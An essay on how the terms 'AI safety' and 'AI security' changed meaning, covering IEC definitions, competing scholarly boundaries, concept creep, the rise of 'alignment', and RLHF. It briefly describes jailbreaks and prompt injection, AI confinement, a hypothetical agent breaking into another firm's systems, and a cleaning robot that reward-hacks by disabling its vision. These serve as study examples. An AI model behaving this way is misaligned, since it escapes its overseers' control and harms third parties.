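# How the terms "AI safety" and "AI security" changed meaning, and what followed

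## What "safety" and "security" mean, and how such words widen

"AI safety" and "AI security" refer to work that aims to prevent harm involving artificial intelligence, but neither term has an agreed meaning. Researchers who fear that AI could end human life call their work AI safety, and so do engineers who test the software in self-driving cars and company teams that stop chatbots from producing hate speech. "AI security" can mean protecting an AI company's computers from thieves or protecting a country from weapons built with AI's help. In 2025, two governments dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) became the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

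Both words are much older than AI, and engineers in other industries gave them fairly exact meanings.

### The engineering definitions

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers the electronic controls that keep machinery, vehicles and medical devices from hurting people. Its first edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, including injury that follows indirectly from damage to property or the environment. A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context, according to the current values of society. A second edition replaced the first in 2010 and kept the risk-based approach.

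A system that is safe by this definition can still kill somebody, if it does so rarely enough. For a single system in continuous use, the lowest rate of dangerous failure that the IEC allows anyone to claim is 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion hours.

The definition leaves open what counts as harm and what counts as acceptable, and both matter for what later happened to the word. The 1998 vocabulary leaves out environmental damage that injures nobody, so engineers who want to include it have to widen the scope explicitly. *Definitions and Terminology*, a glossary for safety engineers, includes property damage, pollution and any other loss that regulators or stakeholders regard as bad. If harm is that broad, a wrongly refused loan could be a safety problem without any change to the definition of safety itself. IEC ties acceptability to social values, so what counts as acceptable changes when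 those values do. The word's meaning may also change in a phrase such as "AI safety". The entry for *safety* in Electropedia, IEC's online dictionary, carries a warning that the meaning can change gradually or completely in combination with other words, as in "product safety" or "safety belt".

Security, unlike safety, involves a person who wants the harm to happen. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. If Alice worries about noise on the line, she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. If Bob computes a different number from the text he receives, something went wrong in transit. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who deliberately rewrites the message and computes a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's change, even one that noise could also have caused, Alice needs a code that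 depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the mathematics differs too. Accidents tend to recur at fairly stable rates, which engineers can estimate from past data, but attackers adapt. Someone who knows about a fault that chance would trigger one time in a million can trigger it every time, so security specialists plan for the worst case. A one-in-a-billion failure rate of the IEC kind is therefore weak evidence about what happens under attack.

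Some industries have separate institutions for safety and security. Qi and colleagues note that in the nuclear field, states negotiated separate agreements on safety (accidents) and security (malicious acts), and the two communities developed different rules for sharing information. In 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that they would benefit from working together more.

An attack can cause an accident, so a single event can involve both security and safety. Suppose someone takes remote control of a self-driving car and crashes it. Lin and colleagues class the takeover as a security breach and the crash as a safety failure. Qi and colleagues describe the same sort of event as a causal chain that starts with a failure to protect the system and ends with injury to the world around it. The two words apply to different links of the chain, which is harmless until a law or an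 agency has responsibility for only one of them.

### Languages with one word for both

Many languages have one word that can mean either safety or security. In Chinese, *shipin anquan* is food safety and *guojia anquan* is national security. German *Sicherheit* is just as broad, and specialists add a qualifier when they need one, as in *funktionale Sicherheit* (functional safety) and *Informationssicherheit* (information security). The French title of IEC's standard translates "functional safety" as *sécurité fonctionnelle*. A collection of national definitions of "safety" by Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, includes a meaning of Spanish *seguridad* from disaster relief that extends to protecting "la paz social" (social peace).

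English translators of policy texts have to choose between the two words. A Chinese document that calls for work on *rengong zhineng anquan* may be translated as a call for AI safety or for AI security. An English reader will take the first as a worry about accidents or runaway systems and the second as a worry about hackers or foreign powers. The drafters may have meant either or both, and only the surrounding text can settle it. Translation from English can also hide the distinction. A German newspaper could have kept calling the British institute a *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* after its name changed, giving readers no sign of the change.

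### Six senses and five cases

"AI safety" has at least four meanings. In the catastrophic-risk sense, it means preventing AI from causing mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In the engineering sense, which is close to the IEC's definition, it means keeping the risk of injury to people, or damage to property or the environment, at an acceptable level. In the content sense, it means stopping a model from producing output that people judge harmful, such as hate speech, sexual material or advice on self-harm. The all-harms sense covers any harm from AI, including bias, loss of privacy and economic harm.

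"AI security" has two meanings. In the system-protection sense, it means protecting AI systems, their data and their weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from attack, theft and tampering. In the national-security sense, it means protecting a country from serious threats that AI creates or strengthens, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The table sorts five cases by these senses. An "agent" here is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision.

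| Case | Safety: catastrophic risk | Safety: engineering | Safety: content | Safety: all harms | Security: system protection | Security: national security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a user to self-harm | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A lending model is biased against some applicants | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Only through later use | Only through later use | Only through later use | Only through later use | Yes | If a hostile state or group obtains them |
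| A model helps a user make a pathogen | If the pathogen could kill on a mass scale | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Only if the user broke a safeguard | Yes |
| An agent exceeds its instructions and enters another firm's systems | Only as an early sign | If damage follows | No | Yes | Doubtful | If the target is important enough |

Only the all-harms sense covers the biased lending model. Someone who drops that sense has no other word in the table for the case and will have to call it discrimination or unfairness, which may be no loss. When a model's weights are stolen, the theft harms the company that owns the model, but no AI system has yet harmed anyone, so even the broadest meaning of safety covers the case only through what the thief does next.

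The pathogen case fits more senses than any other, but one entry is doubtful because safety engineers take only some misuse into account. The IEC calls this "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that results from common human behaviour. A distressed person's reliance on a chatbot for advice easily fits that definition. Trying to make a biological weapon is hardly common behaviour, though one could argue that someone among hundreds of millions of users will try.

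The agent is the hardest case to classify. Its intrusion is an ordinary computer break-in for the firm whose systems it enters, and a failure of control for the firm that runs it. However, "loss of control" usually means that people cannot readily regain control, and here they may be able to switch the agent off within minutes. The system-protection sense fits badly because it concerns attacks on AI systems, and in this case the AI is the attacker.

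### Two attempts to draw the line

Deliberate misuse of a model that works as designed is a good test of any proposed boundary between safety and security. For example, a model with no rule against questions about pathogens might give accurate laboratory instructions to a user who wants to kill people. In that case, nobody has hacked the model and it hasn't malfunctioned.

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. They object to the broader usage in the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, led by Yoshua Bengio, which counts preventing the use of AI for nefarious purposes as part of safety. They classify malicious misuse under security instead.

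Lin and colleagues' definition of security does not quite cover the test case of the pathogen recipe. They break a security problem down into an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability that the adversary exploits. The test case certainly has an adversary. But the user leaves intact the assets they list, such as the model, its data, the computers it runs on and the functions it performs, and does not compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, the classic goals of computer security. There is also no vulnerability, unless the model's willingness to answer counts as one. Their definition of safety does not settle the matter either, because the user intended the harm and the developer did not, and Lin and colleagues do not specify whose intention decides. Their summary of chatbot risks puts avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and preventing intentional misuse under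 security, so the pathogen recipe appears to fall under both.

The paper's main example of malicious misuse, prompt injection, obscures this gap. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that makes a model disregard its restrictions. The definition of security clearly covers this because the attack targets the model's filters as well as harming the outside world, but it would not clearly cover the same harm if the model had no filters.

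Qi and colleagues use two distinctions where Lin and colleagues use one. The first concerns objectives. Safety aims to prevent a system from harming the world outside it, while security aims to protect the system from malicious outsiders. The second concerns the threat model, which is the assumption about whether harm comes from accidents or from an adversary. Historically, safety was loosely associated with accidents and security with adversaries, but Qi and colleagues observe that adversaries have become more important to safety work, particularly where existential risk is at stake.

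The test case is therefore a safety problem that involves an adversary. If the model had a safeguard and the user broke it, there is also a security failure, whether or not the recipe works. Qi and colleagues use this point to answer critics of research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions), who argue that the bomb-making instructions obtained this way are too naive to be dangerous. Even if they are, the safeguard has failed, and a better model behind the same safeguard could reveal more dangerous information. Qi and colleagues also include protection against "exploitation" under security, which could be read to cover the poisoner's use of the model. That reading seems a stretch, because their examples, such as poisoned training data and the extraction of private data, all involve interference with the system's own properties.

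Their scheme also leaves some doubt about who counts as an "adversary". Casual users sometimes provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay, and it is unclear whether that is an attack.

The 2024 framework therefore handles misuse better, but it produces two answers where an official may want one, and a minister cannot use it to decide which agency should take the case. Qi and colleagues accept this. They leave the definitions to others and argue that risk management has to include both sets of objectives, whatever people call them. They worry that academics will ask for "AI safety" regulation with attacks in mind, and that policymakers who keep the two words apart will then write rules that omit security. That scenario is hypothetical, but they also give a real example from research funding. The US National Science Foundation's programme on *Safe Learning-Enabled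 Systems* excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a military research funder, supported that sort of work under a different programme.

### The ambiguity of "AI security"

Replacing "safety" with "security" does not solve the problem, because the meaning of "security" has changed too. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a research agenda from authors at RAND, the security company Irregular and several other organisations, describes how the term has widened over the past decade. Early work on AI security dealt mostly with inputs that fool a classifier and with poisoned training data. The term now also covers the protection of model weights, tests of whether models make cyberattacks easier, AI tools for defenders, and methods of containing AI agents that may turn malicious. The agenda adopts this wide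 meaning but limits it to cybersecurity. It notes that the term is also used for AI's role in national security strategy, and places that use outside its primary scope.

This definition is wider than the system-protection sense, and it would change the runaway agent's entry from "doubtful" to "yes". It is also hard to separate from national security, because most people would use that term for the project the experts rated most important, a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging American AI.

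Gekker and colleagues treat the double meaning as a practical problem and include a standard taxonomy among their recommendations. To rank 68 candidate projects they held a workshop with 14 participants from industry, government and civil society, who scored importance. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and researchers counted the efforts already under way. The formula was

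$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

Work on terminology scored 0.51 for cost-effectiveness, against 2.29 for the leader, a shared hub of security resources. It ranks ninth on the published list of cost-effective priorities but tenth by raw score, because the list omits a higher-scoring project that already appears among the most important ones. For importance, it scored 15.20 on a scale from −10 to 100, well below the tenth-ranked project's 35.20. The experts apparently thought clearer terms would be cheap and useful, but less important than other projects.

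These numbers are not very reliable, because the scale converts a mark of 4 out of 5 into 10 points and a mark of 5 into 100. In a panel of ten, a single 5 contributes ten points to the average. Several authors also disclose that they work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, but these conflicts concern auditing, testing and the monitoring of agents, and have little bearing on this item.

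They propose several projects, including a glossary that is updated as usage changes, surveys of how different communities use the terms, and a review of ambiguous wording in AI laws. They also caution that some disputes over words are really disagreements about goals or assumptions, which a glossary can record but not resolve. This caution applies equally to the two papers on the line between safety and security.

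### Concept creep and renaming

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam proposed a theory of "concept creep", which *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) defines as the gradual expansion of the meaning of harm-related concepts. A concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of thing, and vertically when they apply it to milder cases.

Bullying is one of Haslam's original examples. In the 1970s, researchers used the word for intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful one. It then spread horizontally to adults in workplaces, to shunning as well as intimidation, and to behaviour online. It also spread vertically, so that an act could count as bullying even if it happened only once, was unintentional, or targeted someone of equal or greater power. The philosophy paper *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding,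 and collective attention* (2025) also takes from Haslam's account that the victim's perception of events became decisive.

Some quantitative evidence supports the theory. Haslam and colleagues report a study of about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018, in which several harm-related words became more frequent and some became broader. "Addiction", for instance, came to refer less to substances and more to behaviours such as gaming. They also report that, contrary to expectations, a meta-analysis of official psychiatric diagnoses between 1980 and 2013 found no general loosening of the criteria, although a few disorders, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, did expand. Creep therefore needs to be demonstrated for each word rather than assumed.

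Haslam suggested several causes, including a growing cultural sensitivity to harm and the decline of severe violence in the West, which may have led people to apply the old concepts to lesser threats. He thought a wider concept could draw attention to neglected suffering, as when people began to class negligent parenting as abuse, but could also trivialise severe cases and make people over-sensitive to minor ones.

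"Safety" is a natural candidate for this process because the IEC defines it in terms of harm. It widens horizontally when people count new kinds of thing as harm, and vertically when they stop accepting risks they used to accept. Calling a biased lending model unsafe extends the word horizontally, from physical injury to a different kind of harm. Calling a rude chatbot unsafe extends it, roughly, vertically, from dangerous chatbots to milder cases. Fearnley and Habli have applied Haslam's theory to AI in this way. But creep needs a starting point, and "AI safety" has more than one candidate. Someone who starts from human extinction would see a warehouse robot breaking a worker's arm as a much milder case under the same name, while an engineer trained on IEC 61508 would see the broken arm as the standard case and extinction as the later addition.

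Renaming differs from concept creep, in which a word stays the same while its meaning shifts over years through the habits of many speakers, without an announcement. In a renaming, an identifiable body changes the word on a particular day, usually with reasons, and the work it describes may or may not change too. Deliberately narrowing a term is not creep either. *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?* explains that excluding milder cases counts as contraction in Haslam's theory. The British decision of 2025 therefore falls outside the theory, even if years of creep had given ministers a motive for it. Counts of word use could help to establish that the creep happened, but showing the motive would require evidence about the decision itself and about what the institute did before and after it.

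## How researchers came to use "AI safety" for many kinds of harm

### From "Friendly AI" to "AI safety engineering"

The people who organised early around the danger of superintelligent machines called their subject "Friendly AI" rather than "AI safety". Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term for a hypothetical superintelligence that reliably acts on human values. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), initially hoped to create one. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* says the institute's mission then shifted towards reducing the risk of an unfriendly AI, and dates the "mainstreaming of AI safety" to between 2013 and 2022.

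In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, Roman Yampolskiy (2013), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, criticized machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make moral judgments. He argued that ethical norms are not universal, so no moral code could satisfy all of humanity, and that a machine with only human standards would sometimes behave immorally, as people do. Borrowing vocabulary from engineers, he proposed a new field, "AI Safety Engineering", to produce machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding".

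Nearly everything in the paper concerns superintelligence, though the name suggests guard rails and circuit breakers. Yampolskiy's main proposal was confinement, or running an AI in a sealed environment with every unauthorised channel to the outside blocked. Its operators would ask only "safe questions", which people could eventually answer without help. For example, a scientist might have two possible cures for cancer that are equally likely to work and each need three years of testing. The AI could say which to test first. Its answer would fit in a single bit, leaving little room for a hidden message, and a bad answer would delay the cure by three years. The field's "grand challenge" was to design safety mechanisms that would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement.

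Yampolskiy wanted review boards to restrict work that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to solve problems in any domain. He had no comparable plans for ordinary software, and considered research on mail sorting or spellchecking ethical and free of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects).

By 2013, therefore, the engineering label had appeared in print with the catastrophic-risk sense. The phrase "AI safety" was probably somewhat older, since Yampolskiy wrote of "AI safety research" as something that already existed. He also openly sought academic respectability for the subject, calling for specialised journals and conferences that he expected to attract more scientists and make it mainstream.

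In an interview that MIRI published, Yampolskiy compared AI design to product design, in which the only concern is product liability. A drone that chooses its own targets has to make an ethical decision, while a drone that finds targets and waits for a human to fire does not. The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, thought this approach might suit limited systems but would fail for fully autonomous machines, which would need goals that match people's. Yampolskiy agreed that it would fail and concluded that nobody should build such machines. In his view, safety engineering could at best delay the problems that his paper was mostly about.

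Three years later he applied the term to existing systems as well. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) collected reported failures of AI. It rated safety failures of narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) about as serious as cybersecurity failures, and put failures of general AI in a different class.

### "Concrete Problems" and the cleaning robot

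In 2015 many AI researchers signed an open letter about gaining AI's benefits while avoiding its pitfalls. A paper on research priorities from the same year used the phrase "robust and beneficial" in its title to describe AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed both among earlier calls for work on safety. That paper, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, became a standard reference.

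Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. They noted that people often called reducing this risk "AI safety" in public discussions. They illustrated the risk with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision (reward hacking). It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to check every item (the problem of scalable oversight). While trying out ways to mop, it might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration). If it learned to clean in offices, it might do something dangerous in a factory, because the surroundings differ from those it trained in (distributional shift).

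The vase example shows why these problems need research as well as care. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but cannot list every object the robot should leave alone. A more general fix is to penalise any change to the environment, measured as a distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between its present and initial states. But the robot would then resist every change, including those made by people. The designer could instead compare the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can also cause harm, for instance when the robot is carrying something heavy.

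Amodei and colleagues recognized that the same reasoning applies to far more powerful machines. They observed that public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without these scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. They expected empirical work on modern machine learning to help with both short-term and long-term risks.

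The IEC limits harm mainly to physical injury, whereas Amodei and colleagues defined an accident by its cause and accepted any kind of harm. One of their examples, in the discussion of distributional shift, is a language model that produces offensive text that it rates, with high confidence, as unproblematic. Their paper was therefore treating offensive output as a safety problem years before companies filtered chatbots.

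*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set aside privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and economic policy as other topics that deserved support, and listed them near the end under the heading "Related Problems in Safety". But a lending model that discriminates against its designers' wishes is also unintended and harmful, and it may well result from poor design. The paper's definition would have covered such a model, but its choice of topics left it out. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, later compared three of the paper's problems with real cases and looked for aspects that the original framework had missed.

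### Krueger's account of the broadening

David Krueger has worked for years on existential risk from AI and was a founding research director at AISI. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger (2026) recalls that his community adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an effort to legitimize work on extinction risk by broadening it to include goals such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing, and he cites "Concrete Problems" as an example. He thinks the effort partly succeeded. For example, Yarin Gal, another research director at AISI, described his own field as AI safety but did not apply the narrower label "existential safety" to himself.

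Krueger, a participant, wrote this recollection about a decade later and presents the motive as his own view. He names no meeting or document in which anyone decided on the strategy. The date needs some correction, because Yampolskiy was using the phrase by 2013. Yampolskiy's paper supports the idea that people in this circle wanted legitimacy, though he sought it by using the name of an engineering discipline and wrote almost entirely about catastrophic harm.

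"Concrete Problems" is better evidence that the term broadened than that researchers broadened it to look respectable. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they avoided extreme scenarios for the sake of precision and practical usefulness. They may also have wanted to look respectable, which few authors would admit in a paper, but the reasons they gave are good ones on their own.

### Fairness research grew up separately

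Researchers who studied discrimination by algorithms set up their own workshop and conference. The workshop, on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, first met in 2014, and the conference followed in 2018. "Concrete Problems" cites work on fairness and transparency as related research.

Krueger remembers that people used to distinguish "short-term safety" from "long-term safety". The short-term category grouped fairness, accountability and transparency with keeping cars from crashing, although he regards the two fields as almost entirely separate. He disliked the distinction for that reason, and also because calling extinction a long-term problem assumed that it was far away.

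Outsiders could still easily miss the separation. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recounts a talk that the quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson gave in November 2022, soon after he began a year of safety work at OpenAI. Months earlier, Aaronson had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", and he compared them to the feuding liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. In a 2023 essay, *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*, the linguist Emily Bender objected to the idea that there had been a split.

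If the two fields started separately, then someone must have brought bias under the "AI safety" label later, rather than bias having begun as a branch of AI safety and split off.

### The search for a narrower word

Once "AI safety" covered ordinary accidents, people who cared mainly about extinction needed another term for their concern. The most successful was "alignment". A contributor to the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined* recalls that Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, suggested the word to MIRI in 2014. Another participant says that Russell and MIRI both wanted to replace "Friendly AI" and disliked "the control problem", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase. Russell used "value alignment", but MIRI dropped "value" because its staff feared that people would mistake teaching a machine human values, which was one part of the problem, for the whole.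 Another contributor to the discussion names a 2014 research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, as MIRI's first paper to use the term.

The term "alignment" spread to the large laboratories. The discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* mentions alignment papers from DeepMind and an alignment team at OpenAI, led by Jan Leike. One participant, who taught the subject to undergraduates at Smith College, still preferred "AI safety" because newcomers understood it immediately. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common term for technical work on existential risk, but that "alignment" had overtaken it and was more specific.

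The term "alignment" soon became less specific. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger traces the change to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next piece of text. Given a list of English fruit names with French translations, it could supply the next translation, but it didn't follow plain instructions. Developers used alignment techniques to turn it into a product that anyone could use. AI researchers then began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want.

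Krueger objects that this mixes up motive and ability. Alignment in the original sense concerns what an AI is trying to do, and a well-aligned model can still fail at a task because it lacks the necessary knowledge. He also thinks the looser usage makes the situation look better than it is, since a company that calls its model aligned usually means that the model seems aligned to its staff. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* puts the complaint more sharply, saying that alignment researchers were "building a product that people will pay for" instead of preventing extinction.

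*What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022) shows the word partway through this change. Its author preferred the term "alignment", though he said it was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill". He worried that "safety" suggested a refusal to take any risk, or a machine so limited that it would be harmless and useless. He called an AGI safe if deploying it carried at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, a far less strict standard than the IEC's one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The figure is less strange given that he expected near-certain death by default and thought that anyone who could reach even odds could probably do much better. Still, few people outside his circle would recognise this as a meaning of "safe".

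A commenter replied that "alignment" was already broken, because OpenAI had applied it to InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, though that work did nothing to reduce existential risk. The commenter thought "safety" at least made people think of machines causing unintended harm, of which extinction was an extreme case. *Don't call it AI alignment* also favored returning to "AI safety", with "AI control" as the name of the technical problem. It held that the important thing was for people to stay in charge, whatever values the machine had.

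Some researchers kept "safety" and added an adjective. Krueger says that his community popularised "existential safety" to fight the dilution of "AI safety", though he credits nobody with inventing the term. "Existential safety" has kept its meaning fairly well among specialists. Other researchers complained that listeners shorten it to "AI safety" and think of self-driving cars again, or take "existential" to mean only extinction. The word also covers futures in which humanity survives but loses most of what it could have achieved.

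Yudkowsky responded with the term "AI notkilleveryoneism", which is hard to confuse with content filtering. One critic reported that Yudkowsky had campaigned to replace both "AI safety" and "AI alignment" with it, and that few people had followed. Some people who shared his worries disliked the name because they weren't confident that a misaligned AI would literally kill everyone. The term has kept its meaning, perhaps only because so few people use it.

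Krueger thinks "AI safety" is again used as shorthand for existential safety, though it also covers much else. A researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

### Three rival histories

In Krueger's account, "AI safety" belonged to people worried about extinction until they diluted the term by widening it. Texts from the period support much of this. Yampolskiy's 2013 agenda is almost entirely about superintelligence, and by 2016 both he and Amodei's group were applying the term to ordinary failures. But the older meaning survived. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) states that the field of AI safety focuses on long-term risks from AGI, then introduces the field's problems through "Concrete Problems" (2016), which was meant to steer discussion away from that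 focus. Some writers evidently read the 2016 paper as a contribution to the narrow field.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from safety engineering instead, and treat both injustice and extinction as additions to the meaning of "safety". They apply Haslam's theory of concept creep. Their baseline definition is close to the IEC's but also covers damage to property and the environment. They chose it because many researchers describe AI safety as a continuation of safety science, industrial standards already contain the definition, and safety scientists broadly agree on what "safety" means.

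From that baseline, "safety" has crept horizontally to systemic injustice, such as biased hiring or propaganda that weakens democracy, and to existential risk, such as a superintelligence that takes control of infrastructure or weapons. It has crept vertically from death, injury and severe trauma to milder psychological harm. Fearnley and Habli's examples include chatbots that make users anxious and social media feeds that encourage compulsive use. They also cite researchers who want safety benchmarks to cover offensive language and sexual content for the sake of users' wellbeing.

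Fearnley and Habli attribute the term's expansion largely to the technology. Older systems followed fixed rules in closed settings, so safety staff at a nuclear plant, for example, had no reason to consider whether the system might manipulate lonely people. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is progress. They think it could improve safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting, because developers would have to state which harms they mean. They list conflict within the field as one drawback.

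This history fits the word "safety" better than the phrase "AI safety". Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly tracking a shift from safety in general to AI safety in particular. Yampolskiy was writing about extinction under the heading of AI safety years before the statements from 2020 onwards that they quote as evidence of creep, so extinction was not a later addition to his version of the field.

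Extinction is also hard to count as a horizontal move. Death is the central case of harm in safety engineering, and the death of everyone looks like more of the same harm rather than a new kind. It is not vertical creep either, because that runs only towards milder cases. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and autonomy. Their reply is persuasive for a future in which people survive under the control of machines, but less so for one in which a machine kills them.

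Part of their case for the baseline rests on *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which reviewed published research to show that AI safety is much wider than extinction risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, up to 1 November 2023, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with a term for some stage of a system's life. The search found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following up 11 influential works, among them "Concrete Problems" and the timeline by Yampolskiy and Spellchecker. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give safety as a motive, or dealt only with one narrow application. That left 383, about 14% of the total.

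The review sorted its 383 papers by the risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for instance classifiers that fail on mislabelled or corrupted data. The other groups, from largest to smallest, covered lack of monitoring, badly specified systems, lack of control enforcement, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks, conditions that change over time, and "undesirable behavior". Only the last group contained papers that directly discuss existential risk. However, research on misaligned goals, which also interests people worried about extinction, was placed under control enforcement. The number of publications grew from 2016 onwards.

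The search terms partly explain this result. "Robust" is an everyday word in machine learning, and a researcher who makes a classifier robust to mislabelled photographs may never have described the work as AI safety. The reviewers excluded some of these cases by requiring that a paper give safety as a motive, but they had to judge that for themselves. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the search also missed most preprints and all posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people concerned with extinction publish much of their work. Their review therefore shows that a great deal of peer-reviewed research fits a broad definition of AI safety, but not what share of people who used the phrase meant it broadly, or when that share changed. Answering those questions would require a record of who wrote "AI safety", in which year and about which harm, that included the forums.

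The review also does not establish that AI safety grew out of older safety engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh infer a "natural extension" because AI safety's topics resemble those of aviation or nuclear safety, but fields can resemble each other without one having come from the other. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described the engineers who verify aircraft collision-avoidance systems as a separate community that had so far paid little attention to modern machine learning.

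Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also describe the opposite change from Krueger. In their view, recent public debate has narrowed a broad engineering tradition to extinction risk. Both accounts can be accurate if they concern different people. Krueger saw his own community widen its use of the term, while engineers and machine-learning researchers, who already used the word, saw it become associated mainly with that community's concerns.

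The remaining account, associated with Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, is that AI safety was always a broad term. There is some support for the view that it covered accidents of every size. "Concrete Problems" cites a proposal from over 20 years earlier to formalise Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids robots to harm humans. It is harder to support the view that the term also covered injustice. Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar wrote in *Science* in 2023 that making advanced AI safe means reducing risks to human rights, social justice and democracy "too". They were arguing about what the term should cover, which isn't evidence of how people had used it.

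Amodei and colleagues left fairness out of their subject in 2016, and the statements Fearnley and Habli quote in favour of including it date from 2023 and 2024. In one of them, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, urged the government in 2023 to adopt an "expansive" definition of AI safety, which suggests that the broad meaning was not yet settled.

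## How companies made content moderation and child protection part of "AI safety"

Technology companies had safety departments long before they sold chatbots. Online marketplaces and social networks have run "trust and safety" teams since around 2000, when eBay was one of the first companies to use the phrase. These teams handle fraud, harassment, illegal content and child protection. They write rules on what users may not post, train software to find it, and employ moderators to judge doubtful cases.

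Alondra Nelson's claim that "AI safety" was always a broad term rests partly on the work of trust-and-safety teams. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes her as saying that academics first scoped the problem of safe algorithms and that these teams built on their work. But Albergotti writes that for most of the previous decade, only a small group worried about catastrophe used the phrase.

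The vocabularies of content moderation and AI safety began to mix when companies started selling language models to the public. If a chatbot writes something vile, its maker gets the same complaints a social media platform would. But no user wrote the text and deleting it solves little, so the company has to change what the model tends to write. OpenAI recruited people from the platforms for this work. Dave Willner, who had helped write Facebook's early content rules, became its head of trust and safety in 2022.

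### Raters decide what is harmful

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of March 2022 described what became the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then adjusted the language model until it produced answers that the reward model scored highly.

A month later Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, which treated harm as a separate target. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. In some conversations they wanted help with a task and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which the researchers then counted as the loser. The reward model gave each reply a score $r$, and the predicted chance that a rater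 would prefer reply A to reply B was

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

Equal scores make an even bet. If A leads by two points, the model expects raters to choose it about 88% of the time.

The formula represents harm only as a preference between two pieces of text. Anthropic gave the crowdworkers no detailed definition of harm and relied on their intuition, so an insult, a racist joke and instructions for a bomb all affected the same score. A safety engineer would want to know how likely an injury was and how bad it would be, but the score contains neither. I think this procedure was very well suited to merging the different meanings of "safety", though nobody seems to have intended that.

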